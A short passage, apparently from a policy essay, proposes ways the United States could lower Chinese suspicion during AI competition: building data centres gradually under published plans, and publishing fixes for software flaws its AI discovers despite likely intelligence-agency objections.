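Spreading out data centres over several years, under published plans, would raise less suspicion than moving equipment during a crisis over Taiwan. The United States could also reduce suspicion by publishing fixes for the software flaws its AI finds, which would protect Chinese hospitals and power stations as well as American ones. Its intelligence agencies would probably object, because the country would lose some ways into Chinese networks.
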